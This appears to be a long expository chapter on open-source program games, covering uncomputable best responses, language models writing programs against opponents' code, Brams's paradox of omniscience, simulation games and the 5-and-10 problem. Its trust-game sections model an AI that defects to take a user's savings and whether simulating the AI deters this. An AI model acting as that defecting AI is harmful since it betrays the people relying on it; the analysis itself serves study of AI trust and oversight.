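### The cost of finding a best response

The four steps are practical as long as the table of paired states is small. *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* (Gilboa, 1988) proved that a program can find a best response to known automata in polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, but that the problem is "difficult" otherwise. The program has to track every combination of its opponents' internal states, and six opponents with ten states each have a million combinations.

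A similar difficulty arises if the reader has several programs and does not know which one it will face. *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990) showed that finding a best response to a random choice among automata is not polynomial in general, but becomes polynomial if the number of possible automata is known in advance. The reader has to track what each candidate would be doing and which candidates the moves so far have ruled out, as in the choice between grim trigger and the constant cooperator.

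Christos Papadimitriou showed in 1992 that designing the best automaton for the reader gets harder as the limit on its number of states gets tighter.

A short program can also have an enormous number of internal states. For example, an opponent might treat the reader's first 100 moves as true-or-false values and put them into a logical formula. If the formula comes out true, the opponent cooperates from then on; otherwise, it defects. The reader can see the formula in the code, but to find the right moves it has to find values that make the formula true, and no known method can do this for every formula in polynomial time. Dynamic programming doesn't help either, because the opponent may need to distinguish up to 2¹⁰⁰ histories.

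### Opponents to which no program has a best response

With enough time, the reader could still find the answer in a finite game, but this can be impossible even in principle when the game has infinitely many rounds. Results on such infinite games usually measure success by the long-run average payoff per round, so a finite number of bad rounds does not lower it.

Some opponents have no best response. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020) describe one for the prisoner's dilemma in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*. It defects until the other player first defects, in round t. From then on, it defects in every round whose number is divisible by t + 1 and cooperates in the others. The other player can then average 3t/(t + 1), which is 1.5 for t = 1, 2.7 for t = 9 and 2.97 for t = 99. Waiting longer to defect always raises this average, but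 a player who never defects gets -1 per round. The lack of a best response does little harm to a player that can read the opponent's code, since it can get arbitrarily close to 3.

A more serious problem arises when a best response to an opponent exists but no program can play it. In *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knoblauch (1994) found the first such opponent for that game under average payoffs. Dargaj and Simonsen use a related construction, whose idea works as follows at the standard payoffs.

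The opponent uses a numbered list of all possible programs. Round 2ᵗ of the game is a test about what program t does when it runs with its own number, t, as input. The player passes by defecting if the program outputs 0 and by cooperating if it outputs anything else. If the program never stops, either move passes. The opponent starts by cooperating, and in every round it runs the programs from past tests for a few more steps. If one of them stops and its output means the player failed that test, the opponent defects forever.

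The opponent is an ordinary program, because it does only a finite amount of work in each round. A best response to it also exists, because a player who passed every test and defected in all other rounds would average 3, the highest payoff in the game. The test rounds become so rare that they do not affect the average.

To see that no program can do this, suppose one could. Running it against the opponent up to round 2ᵗ would give a prediction about program t, "0" if it defects and "not 0" if it cooperates. The prediction would be right whenever program t stops. One could then write a program Q that takes a number t, obtains this prediction, and outputs 1 if the prediction is "0" and 0 if it is "not 0". Q always stops, so the prediction about Q must be right. But when Q is given its own number as input, its output makes that prediction false.

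Every program therefore fails some test. The opponent detects the failure after a finite time, because a player can fail only tests about programs that stop. From then on the player gets at most 0 per round, so its long-run average is at most 0 instead of 3. Reading the opponent's code does not prevent this, even though the code fully describes every test.

Fortnow and Whang found a version in which the opponent runs in polynomial time and a grace period does not help either. The opponent punishes a player for a limited phase whenever the player's move matches what one of the listed programs would have done. A player that is itself a program keeps matching its own entry, so it keeps being punished. With the standard payoffs, which are each 1 lower than the ones Fortnow and Whang use, every program averages at most 1.5, while a player who could avoid all the matches would average 3.

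Dargaj and Simonsen also show that in a two-player game against an opponent that does not randomise, a player can face this problem exactly when the highest payoff in the game is greater than that player's punishment payoff. This is true of the prisoner's dilemma, where the highest payoff is 3 and the punishment payoff is 0. It is not true of rock-paper-scissors, because a reader can run the opponent's code before each round and play the winning reply, which earns the highest payoff every time.

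*Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame, 1996) extended the problem to games in which later rounds count for less. In these games, a program can at least come close to the best response. For example, if each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the game reaches a 51st round only about 0.5% of the time. A reader that plans the first 50 rounds perfectly and defects afterwards loses at most 0.16 points on average, out of a highest possible average total of 30.

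### Language models that answer an opponent's code

The opponents in these proofs are artificial. With more ordinary opponents, the practical question is how much seeing the opponent's code helps a coder write a better program. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with five language models and four programming games: BattleSnake, Halite, RoboCode and RobotRumble. Each model wrote a program to beat a fixed target program, saw the results of 30 games and revised its program, for five rounds. There were 20 targets, five for each game.

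In each run, the models received the rules alone, the rules and a reconstruction of the target's code, or the rules and the true code. Language models produced the reconstructions by watching the targets play and writing test opponents to provoke informative moves. In one BattleSnake run, GPT-5 inferred that the target avoided unsafe moves, headed for the nearest food and preferred vertical moves when two were equally good.

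All five models won most often with the true code, less often with the reconstruction, and least often with only the rules. The models that played worst without the code gained the most from it. GPT-5 gained little overall, because it already won often with only the rules.

Rahmani and colleagues support this pattern with correlations between a model's win rate without the code and its gain from the true code, which range from -0.41 for GPT-5 to -0.81 for DeepSeek-v3.2. These correlations exaggerate the pattern. The gain is the win rate with the code minus the win rate without it, so if the win rate without the code is low by chance, the gain looks larger.

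The trend over the five rounds is better evidence. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini gained a lot from the true code at first, but the gain shrank towards zero as the programs they wrote without it improved. For DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast, the gain lasted. Experiments carry little risk here, because the target starts each game unchanged and, unlike grim trigger, cannot keep punishing an earlier move. A strong model can therefore use trial and error instead of reading the code.

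The instructions told the models to write a robust program first and use the opponent's code only for refinements, which probably reduced the benefit of the true code. Rahmani and colleagues also chose the targets with the most accurate reconstructions, which favours the reconstructed code. The number of runs is unclear, since the main text gives 540, an appendix gives 720, and the full design would need 900. All the targets were fixed programs that did not adapt, and an author who expects opponents to read the code might write something quite different.

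Other work uses language models to write best responses repeatedly. The standard procedure, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a list of strategies, calculates how they do against each other, finds an equilibrium mixture, adds a best response to that mixture and repeats. Usually a neural network learns the best response by playing a very large number of games. In LLM-PSRO, which Bachrach and colleagues introduced in 2025, a language model instead reads the opponents' full source code and writes several candidate programs, and the best one is added to the list.

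*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li et al., 2026) added a feedback loop to this method. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the opponents' code or a summary of it and wrote a program in reply. If the program lost on average against the mixture of opponents, the model received its score and tried again, up to ten times. A variant used AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves many versions of a program in parallel.

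Hennes and colleagues tested the resulting strategies in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written programs from past competitions. The table gives the average score per match and the largest loss to any one opponent.

| Method | Average score | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop, opponents' code | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Feedback loop, summaries | 99.3 | 31.6 |
| Single attempt, summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 |
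| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| PSRO with a neural network | -108.9 | 423.2 |

With the feedback loop, reading code led to a higher average score than reading summaries, but also to a slightly larger worst loss. These scores do not measure how well the model answers code it has read, because it read the programs on its own list, not the 43 in the test. One of those 43 always plays rock, and a reader that knew it was facing that program would score 1,000. The model was also answering a mixture of programs, so its own program had to work out during play which opponent it faced, as in Ben-Porath's problem. AlphaEvolve had the lowest average of the language-model methods but also the smallest worst loss. This fits the aim of PSRO, because as weak strategies drop out of the mixture, the search focuses on holding up against strong ones instead of exploiting weak ones.

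## Reading an opponent that knows it will be read

The opponents in the last section were fixed, and their authors had not prepared for a reader. An author who expects a reader can write code so that the reader's best response benefits the author. In some games, this leaves the reader worse off than if it could not read the code.

### The paradox of omniscience

In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), the political scientist Steven Brams found this problem in Chicken. One driver is an ordinary person and the other is omniscient, which for Brams means that it can predict its opponent's strategy before choosing its own. The ordinary driver knows this.

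The omniscient driver plays its best response, swerving if the ordinary driver will go straight and going straight if the ordinary driver will swerve. The ordinary driver therefore gets 4 by going straight and 2 by swerving, so it goes straight, and the omniscient driver gets 2.

A program that reads its opponent's code is in the position of the omniscient driver in a game of chicken, and the opponent can get it to swerve with one line of code, "go straight". *Strategic moves and commitment*, a set of notes on behavioural economics, explains that a commitment works only if the other player can observe it and nobody can reverse it, as when a driver removes the steering wheel. Source code in a closed game meets both conditions, because the reader sees the code and the referee runs exactly that code.

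There are 78 structurally different games in which two players have two strategies each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Brams found the paradox in six of them, including Chicken. In all six, the ordinary player gets its best outcome and the omniscient player gets a worse one. In two further games, the ordinary player does better than the omniscient one without getting its best outcome. In these two, another outcome would be better for both players, but they cannot reach it if one is omniscient and the other knows this.

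The online post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a similar game from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein, who credit it to Slepnev. A human and a program that can simulate the human completely each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both receive nothing.

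The human knows that the program predicts very well, but not how it works. The program's best response to any number n the human writes is 10 - n, so the human writes 9 and the program writes 1. Writing 10 would be riskier for the human, because the program would then get nothing no matter what it wrote and would have no reason to choose 0.

One commenter on the post objects that the human is a perfect predictor too, since they correctly predict the program's answer. Another points out that a player who shows their number and leaves the room gets the same result. The second comment better explains why the program does badly. The program is responding to a number that is already fixed, and a less capable program in the same position would also write 1.

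The program's author could instead make it answer 9 with 9, so that both players get nothing. But this deters the human only if the human learns of it before choosing, so it works only against opponents that read the program's code. The next section covers such opponents.

### Letting the players move again

Brams resolved the paradox by changing the rules. In his theory of moves, the players' first choices only determine a starting position. Either player may then switch strategy, the other may switch in response, and so on until the player whose turn it is decides to stay. The payoffs depend only on the final position. The textbook chapter *Theory of Moves* adds that play ends if it returns to the starting position, and that a player who wants to leave the starting position can do so even if the other wants to stay.

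Suppose the omniscient driver starts by swerving and the ordinary driver by going straight, so their payoffs are 2 and 4. The omniscient driver switches to straight, and the two are now on a collision course. The ordinary driver can stay on it and get 1, as the omniscient driver would, or swerve and get 2, so it swerves. The omniscient driver now has 4 and makes no further move. If we work backwards in this way from each starting position, we get the following results, with the omniscient driver's payoff first.

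| Starting choices | Payoffs at the start | Final payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the ordinary driver goes straight | 2, 4 | 4, 2 |
| Only the omniscient driver goes straight | 4, 2 | 2, 4 |
| Both go straight | 1, 1 | The first to swerve gets 2, the other 4 |

Swerving is now the better first choice for each driver if the other swerves, and at least as good if the other goes straight. Both drivers therefore swerve and get 3, and the ordinary driver no longer benefits from being predictable.

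This only works if the players can back out of a crash. They plausibly can in a long diplomatic standoff, and Brams (2001) applies the theory to one in *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis*. But backing out is implausible in a single-round program game, where the referee runs each program once and the moves are final. Jordan (2023) argues in *Game theory and omniscience* that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, where the players choose their strategies. Jordan's objection holds for single-round program games, while Brams's result holds for a different game with more moves. Brams (2007) describes a second paradox of omniscience in *Superior Beings* that extra moves may not resolve.

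Extra moves also matter in another way. Brams defines an omnipotent player as one who can keep moving after the other player has to stop, and calls this ability moving power. The textbook's game of Success shows how moving power differs from prediction.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 4 | 4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Top is always better for the row player. If the row player can only predict, the column player picks Left and the row player gets 2. Suppose instead that both players can keep switching their choices, and the row player moves first from the top left. The column player then moves at the bottom left, where it gets 1, and at the top right, where it gets 2. If the row player has moving power, the column player must eventually stop at one of these positions. It chooses the top right, which gives the row player 4. A program can have moving power only if the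 rules give it more turns than its opponent.

### The reader follows and the opponent leads

Economists use "leader" for a player who commits first and "follower" for a player who sees the commitment and responds, after a 1934 model by Heinrich von Stackelberg. A reader is a follower whenever its move depends on the opponent's code and the opponent's move does not depend on the reader's code. This is true even if the reader's author submitted it first.

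The leader can find its best move by working out the follower's best response br(b) to each leader move b, then choosing the b that gives the leader the highest payoff against br(b).

Suppose the base game has a Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises. If the leader plays its part of that equilibrium, the follower's best response is to play the other part. As long as the follower has no other best response, the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff. If there are several such equilibria, the leader can choose the one that gives it the highest payoff. The follower can always get at least its punishment payoff. In Chicken, the players get exactly these minimums, 4 for the leader and 2 for the follower.

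Being read can hurt a leader that would otherwise randomise, as in matching pennies, but in some games it helps both players. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 3 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. If neither can read the other, both may choose the hare because each fears that the other will. A leader that will be read can safely commit to the stag, because the follower will see this and join in.

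The table compares the equilibrium payoffs without reading with the result when the opponent knows it will be read. Each pair lists the reader's payoff first. For Chicken, the stag hunt and the number game, the middle column leaves out equilibria in which the players randomise. For the number game, it also leaves out the case where both write 10.

| Game | Nobody reads | One player reads | Who can gain from reading |
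|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0, 0 on average | 1, -1 | The reader |
| Chicken | 4, 2 or 2, 4 | 2, 4 | The opponent |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Neither |
| Stag hunt | 3, 3 or 1, 1 | 3, 3 | Both |
| Numbers up to 10 | Any pair adding up to 10 | 1, 9 | Usually the opponent |

In Chicken, reading the opponent's code removes the equilibrium that the reader prefers. Whether this hurts the reader depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. A reader that would have received a payoff of 2 anyway is no worse off.

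### Paying to read

Reading another program's code can take a lot of work, so a reader may decide not to bother. The opponent then knows that it might be read, but not whether it will be. Kovařík and colleagues modelled this in a 2023 paper as a simulation game. In addition to the base game's actions, one player, the simulator, can give up an amount c of its payoff to learn the opponent's move before choosing its own. They assume that the simulator then always plays a best response, which rules out threats that would hurt the simulator to carry out, and they note that this limits how widely their results apply.

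The value of information is the amount the simulator gains from knowing the opponent's move instead of only its probabilities. If the opponent plays move b with probability q(b), and u(a, b) is the simulator's payoff from playing a against b, then

value of information = Σ q(b) · max over a of u(a, b) - max over a of Σ q(b) · u(a, b).

The first term is the average payoff if the simulator can choose a different reply to each move. The second is the highest average payoff it can get with a single reply to all of them. The simulator simulates if the value of information is greater than the cost c, doesn't if it is less, and is willing to do either if they are equal. So in any equilibrium where it simulates only some of the time, the value of information must equal c.

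Their main example is a trust game. Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. If it defects, it takes all $150,000. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game is:

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | -100, 150 |
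| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice walks out in every equilibrium, because Bobble would do better by defecting if she trusted it. Now suppose Alice can pay 7 to have a programmer simulate the AI. She would then trust it if it cooperated in the simulation and walk out if it defected.

In equilibrium, Alice cannot always simulate. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save the 7 by trusting Bobble without simulating. But if she always did that, Bobble would defect. So each side has to randomise in a way that leaves the other with no better option.

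Let d be the probability that the AI defects. Alice's average payoffs are

blind trust: 25(1 - d) - 100d = 25 - 125d

simulation: 25(1 - d) + 0 · d - 7 = 18 - 25d.

These are equal when 100d = 7, so the AI defects 7% of the time. Both options then give Alice 16.25.

Let s be the probability that Alice simulates. Bobble gets 25 from cooperating, whether or not she simulates. Defecting gives it 150 if she trusts blindly and 0 if she simulates, or 150(1 - s) on average. The two payoffs are equal when 1 - s = 1/6, so Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Compared with walking out, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, although Alice loses her savings about 1.2% of the time.

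The same equations hold at other costs. At a cost of c, the AI defects with probability c/100, while Alice still simulates with probability 5/6. If the cost falls from 7 to 1, she simulates just as often, but the AI defects only 1% of the time and her average payoff rises to 23.75. At a cost above 20, her average payoff in this equilibrium would be negative, so it no longer exists. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, the simulator's probabilities stay the same as the cost changes and the opponent's change linearly, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium can jump.

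Even at a price of 7, in some equilibria Alice walks out without simulating Bobble. If she expects Bobble to defect at least 72% of the time, simulation is not worth the price, and Bobble has no reason to change its code because she never trusts it. Paying Alice to simulate would remove these equilibria, because simulating would then always be her best choice. Bobble would become a leader in the full sense and would choose to cooperate.

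Kovařík and colleagues extend the result to what they call generalised trust games, in which a commitment by the simulated player would make both players better off than any equilibrium of the base game. If simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, and the simulator's choice between equally good replies never affects the simulated player, the game with simulation has an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the base game.

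### When the option to read does harm

In a zero-sum game, the simulator never does worse than in the original equilibrium, and its opponent never does better. Suppose one player picks a number from 1 to 10 and the other guesses it, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Without simulation, the guesser averages 0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8. If simulating takes 0.5 off the guesser's payoff, the guesser always simulates and gets 1 - 0.5 = 0.5, while the opponent's average payoff falls from 0.8 to -1.

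In other games, the option to simulate can hurt the simulator, even though simulating is voluntary. Kovařík and colleagues show this with the commitment game, in which the row player is the simulator.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Left is always better for the column player, so the row player chooses Down and gets 2, while the column player gets 1. If the column player expects to be simulated, it chooses Right, because the row player will respond with Up and the column player will get 2. Choosing Left would still lead to Down and give it 1. The row player then gets only 1.

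With a small price for looking, the players again randomise. If the row player looks with probability s and otherwise plays Up, the column player gets 2 from Right and 3(1 - s) + s from Left, and these are equal when s = 1/2. At a price of 0.2, the column player chooses Left 10% of the time, and the row player averages 0.9. The old equilibrium, in which the row player gets 2, still exists, so whether the option to look harms the row player depends on which equilibrium the players expect. The old equilibrium disappears only if someone pays the row player to look.

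Simulation can also leave both players worse off. In another example from the same paper, one player invites the other to join a business that would earn each of them 100. The partner would keep their share in an account with a four-letter password. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess has a payoff of -999, so without simulation the first player would never try to steal the money. If simulation is cheap, the first player can learn the password and steal the partner's share, which raises their own payoff to 200 and leaves the partner with -10. The partner expects this and refuses to join, so both miss out on the 100.

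In some games, the players can profit only if the price of simulation is moderate. Either player can refuse to take part, and the arrangement is unfair to the simulator if it never simulates and to the opponent if it always does.

### Reading only the probabilities

In all these examples, the simulator learns the exact move, including the result of any randomisation. But an opponent may have a source of randomness that the simulator cannot predict, like the hidden coin in matching pennies. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) studied the case where the simulator learns only the probability of each move, in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*.

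In their basic trust game, Bob sends a robot to borrow money from Alice, who can pay 2 to analyse the robot. Payoffs are again in thousands of dollars.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | -100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice could learn the exact move, the robot would defect 2% of the time and she would simulate with probability 4/5, by the same calculation as before. She would average 17.6 and Bob would average 20.

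If she learns only the probabilities, this cooperation breaks down. Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still trust it after seeing its code. He can continue in this way for as long as trusting the robot gives her a positive average payoff. If the robot cooperates with probability p, that payoff is

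20p - 100(1 - p) = 120p - 100,

which reaches zero at p = 100/120, or about 83%. At this point, Bob's average payoff from being trusted is about 33 instead of 20.

Alice needs the robot to cooperate at least 102/120 = 85% of the time to earn back the 2 she paid. But once she has paid, the money is gone whatever she does, so she would still trust an 83% robot. Bob therefore has no reason to keep the rate as high as 85%. Alice foresees this and does not pay for the analysis. Without it, Bob's best choice is a robot that always defects, so she walks out and both get 0.

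Alice's only alternative to trusting the robot is worth nothing to her, so Bob can keep almost all the benefit of her trust. The follow-up paper shows that a third option, trusting the robot partially, can solve this problem. For example, Alice could use a safer banking system with higher taxes. The robot cannot tell how far she trusts it. In the table below, Alice's choices run across the top, and her payoff still comes first.

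| | Full trust | Partial trust | Walk out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot defects** | -100, 100 | -25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Partial trust gives Alice 10p - 25(1 - p) = 35p - 25 on average. Full trust is at least as good when

120p - 100 ≥ 35p - 25, or p ≥ 75/85 ≈ 88.2%.

If Bob's robot cooperates less than 88.2% of the time, Alice switches to partial trust after reading its code, and Bob loses much more than he gains from the extra defections. He therefore sets the rate at 88.2%, where Alice still averages about 5.9 before the deduction for the analysis.

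She also needs a reason to pay to look, since she could get the same 5.9 by partially trusting this robot without looking. In equilibrium, Bob gives her one by occasionally sending a robot that always defects. If he does this with probability r, looking saves Alice 25r on average compared with blind partial trust, which equals the price of 2 when r = 8%. For Bob to be willing to send either robot, Alice has to look with probability 9/29, or about 31%. She then averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2, so both do better than if she walked out.

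Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for a wider class of games with several levels of trust, provided that Bob's payoff from full trust and cooperation is high enough. Reading probabilities can also help when the players must first agree on one of several projects and then trust each other to carry it out.

Letting the robot see Alice's move before choosing its own does not help her, as long as the robot never picks a reply when another would be better for both players. Such a robot can respond harshly to every move except the one Bob wants her to make. Bob can then leave her with no more than she could have guaranteed herself, so she has nothing to gain from paying to look.

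Being able to read less is sometimes an advantage. A business partner who chooses a password with hidden randomness is safe from a reader who learns only the probabilities, so the two can still work together. The follow-up paper uses this to construct games in which reading probabilities makes both players better off but reading exact moves does not. In a strictly closed game, the reader could compute the password from the seed, so the partner would not be protected.

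No known method can quickly decide in every case whether reading will help. Kovařík and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to decide whether reading probabilities adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than all the existing ones, which means the problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Deciding only whether the reader gains, or only whether the opponent does, is also NP-hard.

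The proof combines a game in which reading always makes a good outcome possible with a game that may or may not already have an equally good outcome. Working out how well the players could do without reading is difficult in general, but the calculation is short for small games like the ones here.

### When to read and when to be seen not to

The author of a program that could read its opponent's exact move can use the following test if the opponent will know about it.

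1. For each move the opponent could make, find the reader's best response and both players' payoffs.
2. Find the move that gives the opponent the highest payoff after that response. Take the reader's payoff there and subtract the price of reading.
3. Work out what the reader would get if the opponent knew that it could not read.
4. If the result of step 2 is higher, the program should read, and its author should make sure that the opponent knows. If the result of step 3 is higher, the program should be seen not to read.

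Step 2 slightly overstates the benefit when reading has a price, because the opponent will sometimes gamble that the reader has not looked. In Alice's game with Bobble, the step 2 estimate is 25 - 7 = 18, while her true average is 16.25. Both are well above the 0 she gets without simulation, so she should simulate and tell Bobble that she can. Simulating in secret would not help her, because Bobble would still use an AI that defects and she would pay 7 to learn that she should walk out.

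If the reader can learn only the opponent's probabilities, the author should also check the reader's second-best option. The opponent will adjust its probabilities until the reader barely prefers the response the opponent wants. If the second-best option is worth nothing, as in the basic trust game, the reader should not pay to read.

It can be hard to convince an opponent that a program will not read its code. If that code is already fixed and its author did not expect it to be read, reading it can never lower the program's payoff and may raise it, provided that reading is free. The program may therefore have a reason to read even after promising not to, and an opponent that suspects this will still act as the leader. The program's author needs a visible obstacle to reading, such as a rule that withholds the opponent's code.

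A high enough price for reading also helps the row player. In the commitment game, reading is worth at most 2/3 to the row player, and it is worth that much when the column player chooses Left a third of the time. If everyone knows that reading costs more than 2/3, the row player never reads, whatever the column player does. The column player then goes back to Left, and the row player gets 2 instead of the 1 or less it would get in the equilibrium with reading.

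## When the program finds itself in the code it reads

A program can run its opponent's code and respond to the result if the opponent can't read the program's code. But if both can read each other's code, the opponent's move depends on what the program will do, so the program has to predict its own move in order to predict the opponent's.

### Two programs that run each other

The simplest case is the earlier pair of programs in matching pennies. The matcher's program, Copy, runs its opponent and shows the same side, while the opponent's program, Oppose, runs Copy and shows the other side. Neither ever returns a move, because each run waits for another run inside it to finish. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out the same infinite regress between programs that simulate each other to decide whether to cooperate (*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*).

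Better prediction would not help both players, because no pair of moves suits them both. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that two perfect predictors would contradict each other. If the matcher were going to show heads, the opponent would show tails, and the matcher would then show tails too.

The online post *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* calls this an unstable loop. It has no consistent answer, so any prediction about it is either wrong or unrelated to the truth. Two programs that copy each other form a stable loop, because "both heads" and "both tails" are each consistent, although simulation never reaches either answer.

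### The diagonal argument

Let M be any matcher program that returns a move against every opponent. The following program, D, beats it.

1. Run M with D's own code as input.
2. Show the side that M does not show.

M always returns a move, so step 1 finishes. In the real game M again receives D's code, so it shows the same side as in step 1, and D shows the other. M loses however clever it is, because D runs M to find out which side it will show. If D instead shows the same side in step 2, it can play as the matcher and beat any opposing program.

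So no program that always returns a move can win matching pennies against every opponent. No program can correctly predict every program that reads it either, because a matcher that could would always win. This is a diagonal argument, like the proof that some opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma have no computable best response.

The argument fails if the game's rules exclude D, if D lacks the time to run M, if M may run forever, or if M can toss a coin whose result D cannot read. Each of these exceptions provides a way to avoid the argument's conclusion, but each has a drawback.

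### How a program can contain its own code

Step 1 requires D to have its own code, which seems impossible. A program that contained a full copy of itself plus some further instructions would be longer than itself. The solution is to store only part of the program and use that part twice, as in this line of the programming language Python:

`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The text stored in s is a template for the whole line. The final instruction fills the gap marked %r with the template itself, in quotation marks, and turns the double percent sign into a single one. The output is exactly the line above. Programmers call a program that prints its own code a quine.

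A program can do more with its rebuilt code than print it. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, guarantees that for any computation that takes code as input, there is a program that carries out that computation on its own code. For D, the computation is "run M on this code and show the opposite side". A program can therefore refer to itself even if the referee gives it only its opponent's code.

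### Binmore, Canning and the limits of rational play

The economist Ken Binmore (1987) brought this problem into game theory in *Modeling Rational Players*. He imagined players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. Before the game, they exchange numbers that encode their complete designs. A machine that can run any other machine can predict its opponents, but Binmore argued that it cannot do so perfectly "and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". He concluded that perfect rationality is unattainable.

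A theorem from 1990 shows that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, even if all the machines are trying to maximise their payoffs. So the difficulty is not limited to opponents like D, which are designed to thwart one particular program.

Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, found a more positive result by restricting the games and the opponents. If the game belongs to a natural class of solvable games and the opponents also use rational algorithms, a program can play rationally, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible on many other sets of games and opponents, but each set needs its own algorithm.

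Binmore would have seen this restriction as a drawback. He thought rational players should be able to exploit opponents who play badly, and a program designed only for rational opponents may not do so. In an open program game, the program's author also cannot stop someone from submitting a program outside the chosen set.

### Wolpert's limit on mutual prediction

A version of this limit holds for any physical device that observes, predicts or remembers, not only computer programs. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves it, and *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) presents it more simply.

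Let U be the set of possible histories of the universe. An inference device consists of two functions on U. The setup X(u) describes how someone has set the device up in history u, for example which question it has to answer. The conclusion Y(u) is its answer, 1 for yes or -1 for no. The device infers a quantity G if, for every possible value g of that quantity, there is a setup x such that

in every history u with X(u) = x, Y(u) = 1 exactly when G(u) = g.

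No device can infer everything, because none can infer its own conclusion. For example, a device asked "Will your answer be no?" is wrong whether it answers yes or no.

Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Two such devices cannot infer each other's conclusions. If they could, the first device would have a setup that guarantees Y₁ = Y₂, for the question "Does the other answer yes?", and the second would have a setup that guarantees Y₂ = -Y₁, for the question "Does the other answer no?" Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history Y₁ = -Y₁, which is impossible because Y₁ is either 1 or -1.

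If the devices are not distinguishable, they may be able to infer each other. Suppose they always receive the same question. If it is "Does the other answer yes?", both can answer yes and be right. If it is "Does the other answer no?", one can answer yes and the other no, and both are right. The contradiction arises only when they can receive different questions.

In a program game, the players choose their programs independently, so a matching program can meet an opposing one and the condition for the impossibility holds. More computing power does not help, because Wolpert's proof does not depend on how the devices work. In any group of devices that are all distinguishable from each other, at most one can infer all the others. The theorem rules out only guaranteed correctness, so two devices may still predict each other correctly most of the time.

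### Agents inside a world program

The same problem arises if a program reads the code of its whole situation and finds itself there. Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov developed a model of this in online discussions. In their model, a program called world() takes no input and returns a payoff. It calls another program, agent(), which has to choose an action that maximizes the payoff.

If agent() ran world() to see what happens, world() would run agent() again and the regress would start again. Slepnev's agent instead searches for proofs of statements of the form "if agent() returns a, then world() returns u". It then returns the action for which it has proved the highest u. An author can limit the length of the search so that the agent always stops.

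For example, world() might play the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the agent and return one copy's payoff. Both copies run the same code, so they return the same move. The agent can prove that cooperating leads to a payoff of 2 and defecting leads to 0, so it cooperates. The second player can be a differently written program, as long as the agent can prove the two are equivalent.

### Choosing 5 dollars over 10

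This method can fail badly even when an agent only has to choose between taking 5 dollars and taking 10, and its payoff is the amount it takes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y". It takes 5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes 10. If the search is long enough, the agent takes 5.

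The reason is a misleading proof. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent's search succeeds, so it takes 5.
2. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take 10, so the second half is also true. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's proof system can establish this from the code.
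5. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove this about P can also prove P itself. The agent finds a proof and takes 5.

Every step is valid, and P is true of this agent. But P is true only because the agent never takes 10, so it is useless for making a decision. Letting the agent search longer does not correct the mistake, because a longer search is how it finds the proof.

### Attempts to repair the agent

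One repair is for the agent to look for the shortest proof about each action's payoff and take the action with the higher proven payoff. In the simple world, the proofs of the real payoffs are very short, and the agent takes 10. But if someone rewrites the world's code to do the same thing in a more complicated way, these proofs get longer. Demski and Garrabrant point out that misleading proofs can avoid the complicated code, so the agent may find one first.

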